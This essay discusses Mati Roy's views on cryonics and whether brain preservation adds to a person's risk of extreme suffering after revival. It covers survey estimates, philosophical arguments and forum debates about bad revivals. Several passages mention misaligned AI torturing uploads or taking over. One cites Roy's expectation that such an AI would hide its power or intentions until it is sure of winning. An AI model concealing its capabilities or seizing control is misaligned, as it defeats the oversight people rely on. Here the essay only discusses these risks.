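# Mati Roy on revival risks and bad futures for preserved people

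## Brain preservation and what Mati Roy has said about its risks

Mati Roy is an advocate of cryonics and life extension who writes on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning, AI and the long-term future. Cryonics is the storage of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. Roy uses the word more broadly, for any way of preserving a brain with the aim of revival. In September 2024 they published *Cryonics is free*, a short post mostly about price. One commenter gave the risk of extreme suffering after revival as a reason for not signing up, and Roy agreed that the worry made sense.

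Roy had been writing about life extension for some years by then. In May 2020, they posted *What are articles on "lifelogging as life extension"?*, which asked LessWrong readers for material on lifelogging, or recording one's life in enough detail that the records might one day help to reconstruct the person. On *Mati_Roy's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, Roy ranked signing up for cryonics sixth among steps a person could take to live longer, behind sleep, lifelogging and a few others, though they would have older people put it first. Under the 2024 post, they mentioned having signed up with Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona.

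### How preservation and revival are supposed to work

Preservation by cold is the traditional method. The explanatory text in *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which a team starts work the moment the heart stops. They restart the circulation, cool the body to just above freezing, apply a medical antifreeze, then cool the body to −196 °C for storage in liquid nitrogen. The antifreeze is meant to stop ice crystals from damaging the tissue, but it does some damage itself. According to *Less Dead* (2026), a post by Nectome, which sells a competing method, the antifreeze crushes neurons through osmosis.

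Aldehyde fixation locks proteins in place by forming bonds between them, after which the tissue can be stored in a refrigerator. Present biology cannot bring the fixed tissue back to life. Nectome combines the two methods, using fixative to hold the structure and then antifreeze and cold to make it last. Its founder won a prize in 2018 for preserving a pig's brain with fixative and cold so that the connections between neurons could still be traced.

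There are two proposed routes to revival. Repair means mending the original brain and restarting it. Uploading means scanning the brain and running a working copy of it, called an upload or emulation, on a computer. The method of preservation affects which route looks easier. One commenter under Roy's post pointed out that laboratories routinely thaw frozen cell cultures, but nobody can yet reverse fixation. Roy was less sure that this settled much, and thought that restoring a fixed brain to life might be easier than working out the original wiring of a brain damaged by traditional cryonics. They wrote that they would prefer a mixture of fixation and cold, and that upload was "probably fine" too. In other comments, posting as Mati_Roy, they have said they think uploads are conscious. This matters for the worry about suffering because a copy that felt nothing could not suffer.

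Nobody has revived a preserved person by either route. The argument that revival is possible depends on the idea that the brain's structure stores long-term memory and personality, so they can survive a stop in its activity. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) cites surgery in which doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with little effect on memory afterwards. Some avalanche survivors have also kept their memories after long periods without blood flow to the brain. In the most direct test so far, described in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), worms that had learned a behaviour before freezing still showed it after revival. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, nobody has independently replicated it, and the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human.

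### What physicians and neuroscientists estimate

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. They described an elderly patient who was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to the synapses. They asked how likely it was that the brain retained a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, such that reviving the patient might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5%. On the looser question of whether preservation could plausibly allow some form of revival, 27.9% called it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% somewhat or very implausible.

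People also cite a higher figure of 40%, from a survey of 312 neuroscientists that the same three researchers ran in 2024 and published as *What are memories made of?* (2025). They asked about an animal's brain after ideal preservation with aldehyde and cold. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that somebody could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it, and a 40% chance that somebody could build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The emulation estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells in action.

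Answers to the memory question clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few respondents held a view near the 41% median. Response rates were also low, at 12.1% among specialists in memory traces and 7.3% among attendees of a computational neuroscience conference. The median estimates for the first human brain emulation were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by about 2125. These estimates were made in autumn 2024, before more recent rapid progress in AI.

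Neither survey measures the chance that a given person will wake up. The 25.5%, 41% and 40% concern only whether enough information could survive under ideal conditions. The neuroscientists' dates for a first human emulation are relevant to whether anyone will build the technology, but neither group estimated whether the storage would last that long, or whether anyone would want to use the technology on that person's brain. Two of the three researchers also have a professional interest in the answer. McKenzie works at Apex Neuroscience, the research partner of the Oregon organisation that Roy recommends, and Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Bio, a German company that sells cryopreservation. Kendziorra's role is reported in Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, an advocacy page that lists the physician survey under the heading that 28% of US physicians say brain revival is possible, with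 a remark that the medical consensus is growing, and omits the 47% who found it implausible.

For the question of bad futures, the important thing about these numbers is that they cut both ways. Nobody can torment a revived person unless revival works. Suppose *p* is the chance that revival ever becomes possible for a particular preserved person. Given that it does, let *g* be the chance that someone revives them into a good life and *b* the chance that someone revives them into a terrible one. Let *G* and *B* be how much better or worse than staying dead those lives would be, and *c* the cost of signing up. The value of preservation is then roughly

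*p* × (*gG* − *bB*) − *c*.

Halving *p* halves both the hope and the danger. This can make preservation a waste of money, but it cannot change whether the gamble itself is good or bad, because the sign of the bracket does not depend on *p*. This is only approximate, since a crude copy that can suffer might need less surviving information than a faithful one, in which case poor preservation would also shift the balance inside the bracket. The formula is not Roy's, but it shows why a post about price could lead to an argument about suffering. Once *c* is close to zero, a person who thinks only of their own prospects has little to weigh except the bracket.

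### The claim that preservation is free

*Cryonics is free* bases its claim on two offers. Oregon Brain Preservation was accepting people from Washington, Oregon and Northern California for free if it could take two small biopsies and give them to Apex Neuroscience for research. Cryonics Germany was offering free storage of the brain in liquid nitrogen, for what it called humanitarian reasons. Roy concluded that cryonics is now "pretty much money-free", or technically subsidised, and urged readers not to die because of an objection they had thought about for five seconds.

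A commenter called ROM soon said the title was slightly misleading, pointing out that most of what the Oregon organisation does is aldehyde fixation with refrigerated storage, which is not cryonics in the traditional sense. Its cold-storage option cost $5,000 for a brain or $15,000 for a whole head. Roy replied "fair enough" and suggested a longer title saying that subsidies make brain preservation free or nearly free in some regions of the world. But Roy defended using "cryonics" broadly, arguing that preservation in the hope of revival is the core of what people mean by the word.

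The head of Tomorrow Bio was blunter and called it "really a bad title". They thought only people who cannot otherwise pay should use the organisations that work for free, because those organisations will run out of money if everyone does. Tomorrow Bio was about to charge €75,000 to preserve a brain, with €15,000 for long-term storage and €60,000 for standby, stabilisation and transport. This means a team waits near the dying person and starts at once.

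Roy explains that the Oregon service is cheap because it takes only the brain, needs no liquid nitrogen, works with local funeral homes, serves only its own region, and leaves out standby. The free service therefore saves money partly by being slower, whereas the experts in the surveys assumed speed, with the physicians imagining preservation within minutes. Nectome, which works only by appointment and alongside medical aid in dying, puts the limit for a high-quality result at twelve minutes after death. The Oregon programme accepted people up to three days after death without refrigeration, or fourteen days with it. The physicians' 25.5% may not apply to a person who dies at home and reaches Oregon two days later, although being early in the queue would help.

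The German offer has also changed. A later commenter tried to sign up and reported that Cryonics Germany was no longer active. Roy looked into it and found that this was only partly right. The group would still preserve a brain for someone who could not afford to pay, but would send it to Oregon for free indefinite storage instead of keeping it in Germany. Roy recommended Tomorrow Bio for Europeans with the money. The original claim now holds in a narrower form than the title, but it is still significant that some people in some places can have their brains preserved for little or nothing while the subsidy lasts.

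### How the question of suffering came up

A commenter called Error said they had not signed up for cryonics because of cost, inconvenience and s-risks. Removing the cost might be enough to change their mind, they wrote, but they were suspicious of the price and wanted to know how anyone could afford to give the service away.

"S-risk" is short for suffering risk. Writers on the long-term future mostly use it for outcomes with suffering on a vast scale. Error was thinking of what Roy called a personal s-risk, the risk that one particular person undergoes extreme and lasting suffering. Much of the discussion that followed concerned misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. Such an AI might control the world in which preserved people wake, or might wake them itself.

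Nearly all of Roy's reply to Error was about money. They explained that a wealthy person stood behind the Oregon organisation (its founder, Jordan Sparks, as they said when another reader asked), went through the savings, and vouched for the people involved. The suffering worry got one sentence at the end. Roy came back to the subject twice more in the thread, and their remarks, in order, come to this:

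1. "Concerns about personal s-risks makes sense."
2. A living person can still end their life if the risk grows too great, while a preserved person relies on others to carry out that wish.
3. Ending one's life before preservation or after it is not different in kind, but waiting until after keeps an option open.

Roy's comments are brief, two of them reply to someone else's argument, and they do not add up to a worked-out position. Roy gave no probability for a bad revival, did not say how bad a future would have to be before death was preferable, and did not advise anyone against signing up. Roy made the point about keeping an option open only about a speculative hypothesis Error had raised, that every mathematically possible world exists.

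Roy has written about bad futures elsewhere, but not about what they would mean for preserved people. In an undated sketch of a world where anyone can buy an AI agent loyal to their own values, Roy described a pessimistic case in which these agents create others with different goals, which then take over and kill everyone. This case involves death rather than prolonged suffering, and Roy was not confident that the world would avoid it.

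In another undated note, on their Shortform page, Roy considered the idea that repeating the same stretch of life has no value for them, because nothing in it is new. In the same note, they said that they prefer, or at least claim to prefer, an immortal life of torture to any finite life, so long as they would remember it and the experience kept changing. Very few people would agree. If Roy still held that view in 2024, then when they granted Error's worry, they were accepting that other people consider a tormented future worse than death, though they did not think so themselves. Roy did not make that connection in the thread, so this is only one possible reading of a six-word concession.

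## Does preservation add to a person's risk of extreme suffering?

Since the 1960s, advocates of cryonics have argued that a person who signs up has nothing to lose. If they are right, Error's worry was a mistake and Roy had no need to grant it. Robert Ettinger, the physics instructor who first seriously proposed the practice, wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", because with bad luck the frozen would simply stay dead. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, calls this the standard argument. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

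1. A person who goes without preservation is dead for good. (The argument leaves aside any religious afterlife.)
2. A preserved person either stays dead or wakes up.
3. Staying dead in storage is no worse for them than staying dead in a grave.
4. Waking up is better for them than staying dead.
5. The costs of signing up are small enough to ignore.

If all of this holds, preservation is never the worse choice and may be the better one. Game theorists call such an option weakly dominant. The argument is appealing partly because nobody has to estimate the chance of revival, as long as it is above zero. Moen (2015) makes a similar argument in *The case for cryonics*, saying that even a small chance of revival can make cryonics rational, since burial and cremation mean certain, irreversible death.

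Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, models the argument for preservation on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for believing in God on the grounds that a believer may gain everything and stands to lose nothing. Shaw replaces heaven with revival and hell with oblivion, so the wager has no outcome in which anybody suffers. The only possible loss Shaw finds is that God might refuse heaven to someone who tried to avoid death. Shaw thinks this risk is worth taking.

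Roy never stated the argument in full, but one of their comments uses the same comparison. A reader asked how anyone could trust Cryonics Germany with a brain when it could not keep its website's security certificate working. Roy answered that a crematorium is even less likely to keep a brain intact. That is hard to dispute, but for someone with Error's worry, the destruction of the brain is a reason to choose cremation.

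### Story's objection

Story disputes the premise that waking up is better than staying dead. He defines a "Trap Situation" as one in which a person's life will never again be worth living and the person cannot end it. His present-day examples include people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death.

A revived person could end up in one too, since they have little control over who revives them or what world they wake in. In one of Story's cases, future researchers keep a revived person alive for painful study because people from the past are rare and informative. In another, a company runs uploads in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and does not let its profitable residents leave. Fifty years of outside time would feel like 500,000 years of unbearable tedium. Story's earlier essay for a general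 audience, *Cryonics* (2022), adds two cases that don't require cruelty. Preservation might damage the brain so badly that the person wakes with permanent dementia, or the person might wake in a society they cannot adjust to, where the law forbids suicide and the authorities can enforce the ban.

Roy considers only outcomes that are both very bad and plausible enough to take seriously. He excludes the idea that we live in a simulation whose makers punish cryonics users, because no evidence supports it. He also excludes a botched revival that ends in death after a few minutes of pain, which he considers about as bad as no revival.

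The usual answer to people who fear the future is that they can choose not to go on living in it. Ettinger wrote that people who disliked what they saw on waking could destroy themselves or climb back into the freezer, and Shaw makes a similar point about immortals who grow bored. Story's definition is meant to rule out this answer, since a person in a trap can no longer make that choice. He adds that some revived people might be deeply miserable and still unwilling to end their lives, so preservation could leave them worse off even without a trap.

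This defeats only the "nothing to lose" argument, which requires that preservation never turn out worse than declining it. Story says that cryonics might still be a good bet despite the risk, and in the 2022 essay he admits that he does not know how likely a trap is or how anyone would find out. The essay also compares declining preservation to placing a bet that can neither win nor lose, and calls declining arguably "the safer and better" choice. It is fair to call declining safer, but it does not follow that declining is better, because the same reasoning would rule out ever taking a risk.

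A version of this worry had been on LessWrong for years before Roy's post. In a comment beginning *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?*, a user called lukeprog wrote that everyone is dead in most futures, while a tiny fraction of futures are better and a tiny fraction are worse. They could not tell which fraction was larger, or in which they were more likely to be revived. They also found that they would still ask for cremation if cryonics were free and signing up took a ten-question form, so Roy's news about price would not have changed their decision.

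### Alice and Bob

One reader of Roy's post did not see why preservation should affect the risk. In the reader's example, Alice lives for 100 years and is then cremated, while Bob lives for 40 years, spends 60 years frozen, and is then cremated. The reader thought a spiteful AI was about equally likely to torture either of them, because the risk depended only on whether such an AI appeared before the cremation.

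The example works only because Bob's storage ends in the year when a natural life would have ended, so it leaves out the later years that make cryonics different from an ordinary life. Real preservation has no such end date. Oregon Brain Preservation aims to store a brain until revival becomes possible and humane, and the surveyed neuroscientists' median estimate put even a first human emulation about a century away. Unlike Alice, someone who dies at 85 and spends two centuries in storage is exposed to whatever happens during that time.

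Roy did not address that point. They answered that the living can choose to die, while the preserved depend on others to act for them. So even over the same 60 years, Alice and Bob are in different positions, because Bob needs someone to notice that the world is turning bad, remember what he wanted, and act in time. Story points out that the organisation that takes in a body may not be the one looking after it when revival becomes possible. In a discussion on *annabelle's shortform*, another LessWrong page, one commenter said they would not trust a provider to follow an instruction to destroy their brain unless they knew someone there personally and that person had promised to take responsibility. Written instructions may or may not be more reliable, but Roy's remark holds for any arrangement in which the person cannot act for themselves.

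Error replied that they did not have Alice in mind. They were comparing two versions of Bob who both die at 40, only one of whom is frozen. The frozen Bob seemed to them to take on more risk, but they added that he also gained a chance at revival, "which is the whole point after all".

| Person | Years alive | Years in storage | Who can act if the world turns bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 0 | Alice |
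| Bob, frozen | 40 | 60 | Bob for 40 years, then whoever has his brain |
| Bob, not frozen | 40 | 0 | Bob for 40 years, after which no brain remains |

Roy was comparing the top two rows, to ask whether a year in storage is more dangerous than a year alive. Error was comparing the bottom two, to ask whether signing up adds danger. A person deciding about cryonics nearly always faces Error's question, because preservation begins at legal death and the alternative to storage is a grave. The exception is someone who considers ending their life early to be preserved in better condition. For them, Alice's remaining years are a real alternative to storage, and Roy's point counts directly against dying early.

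Another commenter gave an ordering of preferences that someone might hold:

- living now is best;
- being dead with no chance of revival or torture comes second;
- being dead with some chance of each comes last.

A person can consistently accept a small risk of catastrophe while alive, because they get something from life every day, and refuse a similar risk when the only return is a chance of waking up. So being willing to go on living doesn't commit anyone to signing up for preservation. The ordering doesn't show that refusing is right, though, since someone who hopes for more from revival could swap its last two lines.

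### How real is the exit option?

Roy's reply depends on a living person being able to end their own life, which a commenter called nim questioned. Nim wrote that an attempt is much less certain to succeed than most people assume, and that surviving one can do severe and lasting harm to a person's health and freedom. Another commenter, xpym, answered that natural death is often hard as well, and thought nim was giving too much weight to one side. Neither offered evidence, and their exchange doesn't establish what anyone should do.

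The argument about cryonics depends only on whether living people have a way out that preserved people lack, and here nim has a point. A LessWrong writer who took up lukeprog's worry in 2017 noted that brain injury, dementia or coma can leave a person unable to decide anything for years or even decades, and that a hostile power could take over too fast for anyone to react. The writer thought these dangers extremely unlikely and urged readers not to end their lives over them. Since living people have an unreliable way out and preserved people have none of their own, Roy's distinction holds, but only as a difference in degree, and a smaller one than their single sentence suggests.

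### Is this an argument against all life extension?

The objection that preservation exposes a person to more bad futures by extending their existence seems to apply to a heart operation too. In *All of AndyMcKenzie's Comments + Replies*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, AndyMcKenzie calls the worry "mostly a generalized argument against life extension, medicine, pronatalism, etc". He was debating Frank_R, a user who was unenthusiastic about funding brain preservation in case humanity fails to make AI safe, and asked whether the same reasoning would also count against giving people antimalarial drugs.

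Frank_R answered much as Roy did, arguing that a dead person cannot stop a hostile actor from uploading them, whereas a terminally ill person who is pessimistic about the future can still choose cremation. AndyMcKenzie then asked why an AI intent on torture would upload only the preserved and leave the living alone. Frank_R suggested a war or uprising in which many people die in ways that make uploading impossible while the brain banks survive, but conceded that an AI trying to torture everyone would probably have better methods. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and the chance of an outcome with extreme suffering at 1%, and called both figures very subjective. They also supported life extension and admitted that they did not know how to reconcile that with their caution about preservation.

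The LessWrong writer had made a related argument in 2017. The writer argued that people who go on living already accept some chance of a fate worse than death, which suggests that they can tolerate such risks, and that cryonics does not create a new danger. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, the earlier post that this writer was following up, also notes that living people face the risk.

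A commenter replied that someone with *L* years of natural life left is betting that no inescapable bad world arrives within *L* years, while someone who signs up for preservation and could be revived *R* years after death is making the same bet over *L* + *R* years. If the chance per year is small and constant, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of years. A person with 40 years left and 100 years of storage ahead would be exposed for 140 years, three and a half times as long as without preservation. The writer agreed that the probability is higher with cryonics and objected only to talk of opening Pandora's box.

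That concession seems right. On the ordinary assumption that a cremated person stays dead, preservation does add some risk. AndyMcKenzie's reply still works against anyone who treats *any* added risk as decisive, because they would have to refuse the antimalarial drugs too. But a child who survives malaria can expect decades of ordinary life, which far outweigh a remote catastrophe. Preservation offers no such years, only a chance of something very good and a chance of something very bad. Another commenter pointed out in 2017 that anyone who counts unlikely benefits has to count unlikely harms too.

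### The basic inequality

With the cost of signing up close to zero, only the bracket in the earlier formula is left to weigh. Preservation is then worth it for the person concerned if

chance of good revival × its value > chance of bad revival × its harm,

where the value and the harm both measure the distance from simply staying dead. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a good revival is 5% and the chance of a bad one is 0.5%. Then preservation is worth it if 0.05 × value is greater than 0.005 × harm, which means that the harm must be less than 10 times the value.

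It is not obvious whether it would be. If one bad year exactly cancels one good year, Story's 500,000 years in the virtual world would outweigh any good revival shorter than 50,000 years. If a year of torture is much worse than a good year is good, the good life has to be longer still. Shaw calls the benefits of cryonics "virtually infinite", since a revived person might live forever, but a person who cannot die might also suffer forever. If neither side of the inequality has an upper limit, we can't tell which is larger. One reader of Roy's post asked whether the concern was a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome determines a decision. It may be, but if so, Shaw's wager has the same fault.

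The 5% is only a placeholder. *Questioning assumptions*, a forum post that compares brain preservation with other ways of saving lives, gives subjective chances of revival from 0.01% to 75%. Multiplying both chances by the same factor does not change the limit of 10.

The expected value of signing up for cryonics can depend heavily on rare outcomes. In *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, niplav simulated the decision for a 20-year-old and found that signing up was worth $18 million on average, while the median result was a loss of $100,000. The average is high because of a minority of very large gains, and a minority of very large losses could lower it in the same way. An estimate that leaves out bad revivals could therefore be positive when it should be negative.

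The illustration's conclusion depends mostly on the ratio of ten to one, and lukeprog said they could not tell what the ratio should be. Error thought a very bad revival was more likely than a good one. If so, preservation would be worthwhile only if the harm of a very bad revival were smaller than the value of a good one, and few people would say that of torture. Choosing between these estimates requires asking who would revive a preserved person, and why.

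## Who would revive preserved people, and would refusing preservation protect them?

LessWrong readers have collected many of the ways a revival could go badly in *Survey*, a thread started by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Critch likes cryonics and was trying to persuade people he knew to sign up, but he did not want to talk anyone into a decision that was wrong for them. He asked for stories in which cryonics works and the result is bad, ranked by how bad and how plausible they are together. The stories differ mostly in what the reviver wants:

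- **Cruelty:** A rich sadist finds it easier to get hold of preserved brains than of living people, and tortures uploads of them for what feels like thousands of years.
- **Indifference:** Researchers use stored brains for experiments that no ethics board would allow on a legal human. They copy one mind millions of times, much as laboratories grow a cell line, and reset it after each run.
- **Botched repair:** A well-meaning scientist keeps a half-conscious version of someone in delirium for a thousand subjective years while trying to recover them, then gives up.
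- **No rights:** A society that distrusts revived people alters their minds to make them obedient and uses them as a slave caste.

A lack of rights makes the other cases easier, but it is less of a motive in itself. The sadist and the experimenters both take advantage of stored brains having less legal protection than living people.

Critch guessed that the botched repair was around 10 times more likely than the sadist, and maybe 100 times. He would once have said definitely more than 100, but he lowered the figure because so many of his female friends had told him about frightening sexual violence. The ratio doesn't account for how bad each outcome is, and Critch noted that some people might find the sadist more than 100 times worse. If the sadist is 50 times less likely but 200 times worse, he accounts for four times as much expected harm.

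One reader complained that many of the stories had no clear path to becoming real, but suggested that a market in uploads did. People still traffic other people despite laws against slavery, and an illegal trade in uploads would need only one person with access to an upload and a way to copy it. Since uploads could run very fast, they might experience thousands of years of suffering in a few minutes. The reader also thought that one upload would do as well as another for many purposes. If so, buyers would not need most preserved people, and each preserved person would face a small chance of becoming the one that everybody copies.

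Other readers doubted that enslaving revived people would make economic sense, because a society advanced enough to revive the dead would probably have little use for slaves. Somebody might also run a few of the cheap copies in pleasant surroundings out of pity, or keep them comfortably as pets.

### Would only a caring world bother?

The usual reassurance is that reviving someone costs a lot and earns little, so whoever does it probably cares about that person. In a world of constant war, people would also stop refilling the liquid nitrogen long before anyone learned how to revive those preserved in it. These arguments make revival unlikely in many ordinary dystopias, but they don't rule out a sudden takeover by a hostile AI. They also don't address botched repair, because a reviver can care a great deal, like the scientist in Critch's story, and still botch the repair.

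Another LessWrong user thought that selfish revivers could have a stronger motive than benevolent ones. The user argued that a decent society might be in no hurry, and would leave someone in storage if brain damage would make their life miserable. An elite that wanted research subjects, or living relics of the twenty-first century, would worry less about the damage. The user judged selfish revival much more likely than benevolent revival, but gave no evidence beyond these imagined motives.

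In the thread under *Cryonics is free*, nim thought an unfriendly agent would probably disregard suffering while pursuing some other goal. Since every revival takes resources, nim expected people who were profitable to run to get much more running time than the rest. Nim also asked whether refusing preservation would protect anyone from an agent that wanted to maximise suffering. The reply was that it would, unless the agent simulated all possible minds.

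Error was more pessimistic and thought unfriendly agents were much more likely than friendly ones to dominate the future. They accepted that friendly agents seemed more likely to try to revive preserved people, but still concluded that refusing preservation gives up a small chance of something very good to avoid a larger chance of something very bad. That conclusion depends on how often unfriendly agents would revive anyone, which Error did not estimate.

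Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly agents control 10% of futures and revive preserved people in half of them, which gives a 5% chance of a good revival. If unfriendly agents control the other 90% and revive people in 1% of those futures, the chance of a bad revival is 0.9%, so a good revival is more than five times as likely. The two chances are equal if unfriendly agents revive people in a little under 6% of their futures. Error could therefore be right about who will control the future but still be wrong about who would revive people. Even if a good revival is more likely, preservation might not be worth the risk if a bad revival would be bad enough.

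Roy has not estimated either chance. The closest they have come is an idea, posted on Mati_Roy's Shortform page, to broadcast all of humanity's information into space in the hope that aliens would reconstruct us. Roy suggested that misaligned alien AIs might mostly ignore the information, or at least not use it for torture, while friendly ones would put it to good use. If the same holds for brains in storage, they would be left alone in most bad futures. But Roy was writing about aliens, and said only that this was possible.

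A hostile agent might prefer living brains to preserved ones since, as a commenter on Roy's post pointed out, preserved people may have brain damage and know little about the current world. This is a good reason to doubt that the preserved are in more danger than the living, but it is less helpful to Error, who was comparing preservation with cremation. An agent that needs only a few minds will probably take living people, but one that wants every mind it can get can also take the preserved, whereas cremation leaves no brain to take.

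### What AI risk and short timelines change

In 2025, a LessWrong user asked how cryonics could still make sense when the risk of an AI catastrophe was so high. The user argued that most such catastrophes would destroy preserved people along with everyone else, and that in the rest, a misaligned AI might revive people for its own purposes, such as trade. A member of Alcor agreed that a higher chance of extinction makes cryonics less worthwhile, but disagreed that preserved people were more likely targets than the living, because an AI would first have to reconstruct whatever the preservation had destroyed.

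If an AI kills everyone and destroys the storage sites, nobody is revived into either a good life or a terrible one, so this risk mainly makes preservation less likely to matter. A bad revival becomes more likely relative to a good one only if the AI has some use for human minds.

In another discussion that year, some people argued that the early arrival of very capable AI would improve the odds of revival. If AI soon makes revival possible, there are fewer years in which war, bankruptcy or neglect could end storage. This helps someone who will die tomorrow, but a healthy 30-year-old may never need preservation if the same AI ends ageing.

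One participant tested this with a script that estimates the costs and benefits of signing up. When they set the end of ageing at 2030, signing up was not worthwhile at any age. With a date of 2040, it was worthwhile for a 30-year-old only if they waited until age 41 to 45, and the gain was under $10,000. With a date of 2050, the best plan was to wait 13 years, for a gain of about $45,000. The script kept the chance of revival at 5%, so it left out any help AI might give with revival itself.

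Short timelines may reduce the risk of suffering less than in the earlier calculation, which assumed a steady danger each year, so that more years in storage meant more risk. If the arrival of powerful AI largely decides how the future goes, most of the danger comes at that point. Someone in storage then faces it whether they have been there for five years or two hundred.

Preservation might also reduce AI risk. According to Cryonics Society's summary of an essay by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, there would be less pressure to rush dangerous AI for the sake of cures if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine. Cryonics Society calls this speculative commentary. Any such effect is probably tiny at present, because very few people have signed up for cryonics.

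### Roy's own fears about AI

Roy wrote on their Shortform page that they used to think poor cryopreservation was the most likely cause of their death, but now thought misaligned AI was. They thought AI was likely to kill most people alive today.

Their sketch of a world full of personal AI agents gives one way this could happen. In the best case, the agents easily solve the problem of cooperation, and in a middling case people already cooperate well enough to get by. In the pessimistic case, a failure to cooperate leads to the takeover. Everyone would be better off if no agent created others with different goals, but those who hold back lose out to those who don't, and die slightly sooner. Roy also considered a pessimistic version without misaligned AI, in which wars use up everything and leave humans nothing to live on.

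Both pessimistic versions end in extinction, not torture, so the sketch gives little support to Error's worry. In another note, Roy expects a misaligned AI to hide its power or intentions until it is confident of winning. This affects Roy's answer to Error, because if Roy is right, living people may get no warning in time to act, and the advantage Roy said they have over preserved people would be worth least in an AI takeover.

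In a third note, which is closer to the bad revivals in Critch's thread, Roy wondered whether people who constantly use, copy, delete and enslave AI minds would come to see humans as less sacred and be more willing to treat human minds the same way. Roy's stated concern was that this would get in the way of reducing death, but the same change in attitude might also lead a society to give uploads no rights.

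The worst stories depend on Roy being right that uploads are conscious. The millions of experimental copies, Critch's thousand years of delirium and Story's virtual world all involve uploads or something close to them. If uploads aren't conscious, the remaining danger is waking in a single repaired brain, but an upload's happy life would also be worth nothing to the upload. On Roy's view, both the very long good lives and the very long bad ones therefore count. In comments posted as Mati_Roy, Roy was less sure about an exact replay of a mind's past activity, but leaned towards assuming, to be safe, that it matters morally.

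### Do crude copies make refusal pointless?

One commenter under Roy's post argued that the s-risk worry actually favours preservation. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Bad actors already make low-quality copies of people. Scammers clone voices, social networks model their users, and people in South Korea have used AI to make revenge porn.
2. Better copies of this kind are almost inevitable, whether or not anyone preserves the person's brain.
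3. Such a copy would lack nearly all of the person's childhood memories, but those hardly matter to a mind in pain. From the point of view of pain, it would be almost the same person.
4. Refusing preservation therefore doesn't prevent the bad copies. It only makes a faithful revival by a friendly agent harder.
5. A friendly agent could also make so many good copies that the bad ones become a small share of the total.

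The argument is weakest where it moves from the first two steps to the third. A cloned voice has no experiences, and the victim of the scam is the relative who sends the money. To create a copy that suffers, someone would have to build a conscious mind from the records a person left behind, and that mind would need enough in common with the person to count as them. Voice cloning shows that people will misuse personal data, but not that anyone can build such a mind.

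The commenter admitted that the main question was how similar a copy must be to count as the person. They described a worrying possibility that matching an "identity token" would be enough. This token would be a few kilobytes holding the person's name, job, location and similar facts, the sort one remembers on waking up. Copies that count as the person would then be very easy to make.

In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, Turchin and Chernyakov try to estimate how much information it would take to resurrect a person. They cite an estimate of 2.5 gigabytes for a person's conscious memory and think the core of an identity might fit in several megabytes. A description of all the brain's connections would take about 10 million gigabytes. They guess that a resurrection needs between 1 gigabyte and 1 million gigabytes, which leaves open whether anyone could do it from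 records alone.

The argument for preservation works only under some of these answers. If a few kilobytes are enough to recreate someone, refusing preservation gives little protection, but friendly agents could also work from records without the brain. If it takes most of the brain's structure, the crude copies are other people, and cremation does protect Error. The commenter needs a standard on which a suffering copy counts as you with much less information than a copy living a good life would need. Pain may work like that, but a mind with almost none of someone's memories could just as well be a stranger. The stranger's suffering would be terrible, but it would not give the original person a reason to sign up for preservation.

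If records are enough to recreate a person, people who fear a bad revival should worry about their records as well. The lifelogging that Roy recommends would also give someone hostile good material for making a copy.

Turchin and Chernyakov separate the question of how similar a copy's information is from whether the copy is the same observer. Some people think even an exact copy would be someone else, so they have less to fear or hope for from uploads of any quality. In contrast, Syd Lonreiro, a later commenter under Roy's post, drew on Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity to argue that a person continues in every sufficiently good copy. On that view, someone with one happy copy and one tortured copy will live both lives.

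### Could good copies outnumber the bad ones?

The last step of the argument relies on what the thread calls measure, the share or weight of a person's copies or possible futures in which a given thing happens to them. If a hostile agent runs a million copies of someone and a friendly agent runs 999 million, the hostile agent's copies make up 0.1% of the total. A person who thinks of their future as a random draw from those copies would have a one in a thousand chance of a bad future.

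Error replied that this would make little difference if friendly agents were a tiny fraction of the future. The commenter thought friendly AIs could succeed even if they were 0.01% of all AIs, by filling whole regions of space with copies. If every other AI ran bad copies, each friendly one would have to run about 10,000 times as many as each of the others. It could need far fewer, since most unfriendly AIs might run no copies at all. But a hostile AI that cared about the outcome could also fill space with copies, and the commenter gave no reason why the friendly side would win.

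The commenter suggested that friendly AIs might also use acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. Turchin and Chernyakov describe a version for resurrecting people whose information is partly lost. An AI fills the gaps at random, which may produce someone from a parallel world instead of the intended person. AIs in other worlds do the same and produce the people the first AI is missing. This depends on parallel worlds existing and on AIs in them making the same bargain. If it worked, a preserved brain would be helpful but not essential.

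Adding good copies lowers the chance of being a bad one, if chance is the right way to think about it, but even complete success would leave the million bad copies suffering exactly as before. Someone who accepts Lonreiro's view and expects to live every copy's life therefore has no reason to find the 0.1% comforting.

Roy has joked about a similar idea, a "fake-religion" they invented in which a future civilisation simulates all possible people in all possible situations and then uploads them to Utopia. Anyone at any moment would therefore very probably arrive there in one second. Roy presented this as extreme wishful thinking. They did not comment on the serious version in the thread.

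### If every possible continuation exists

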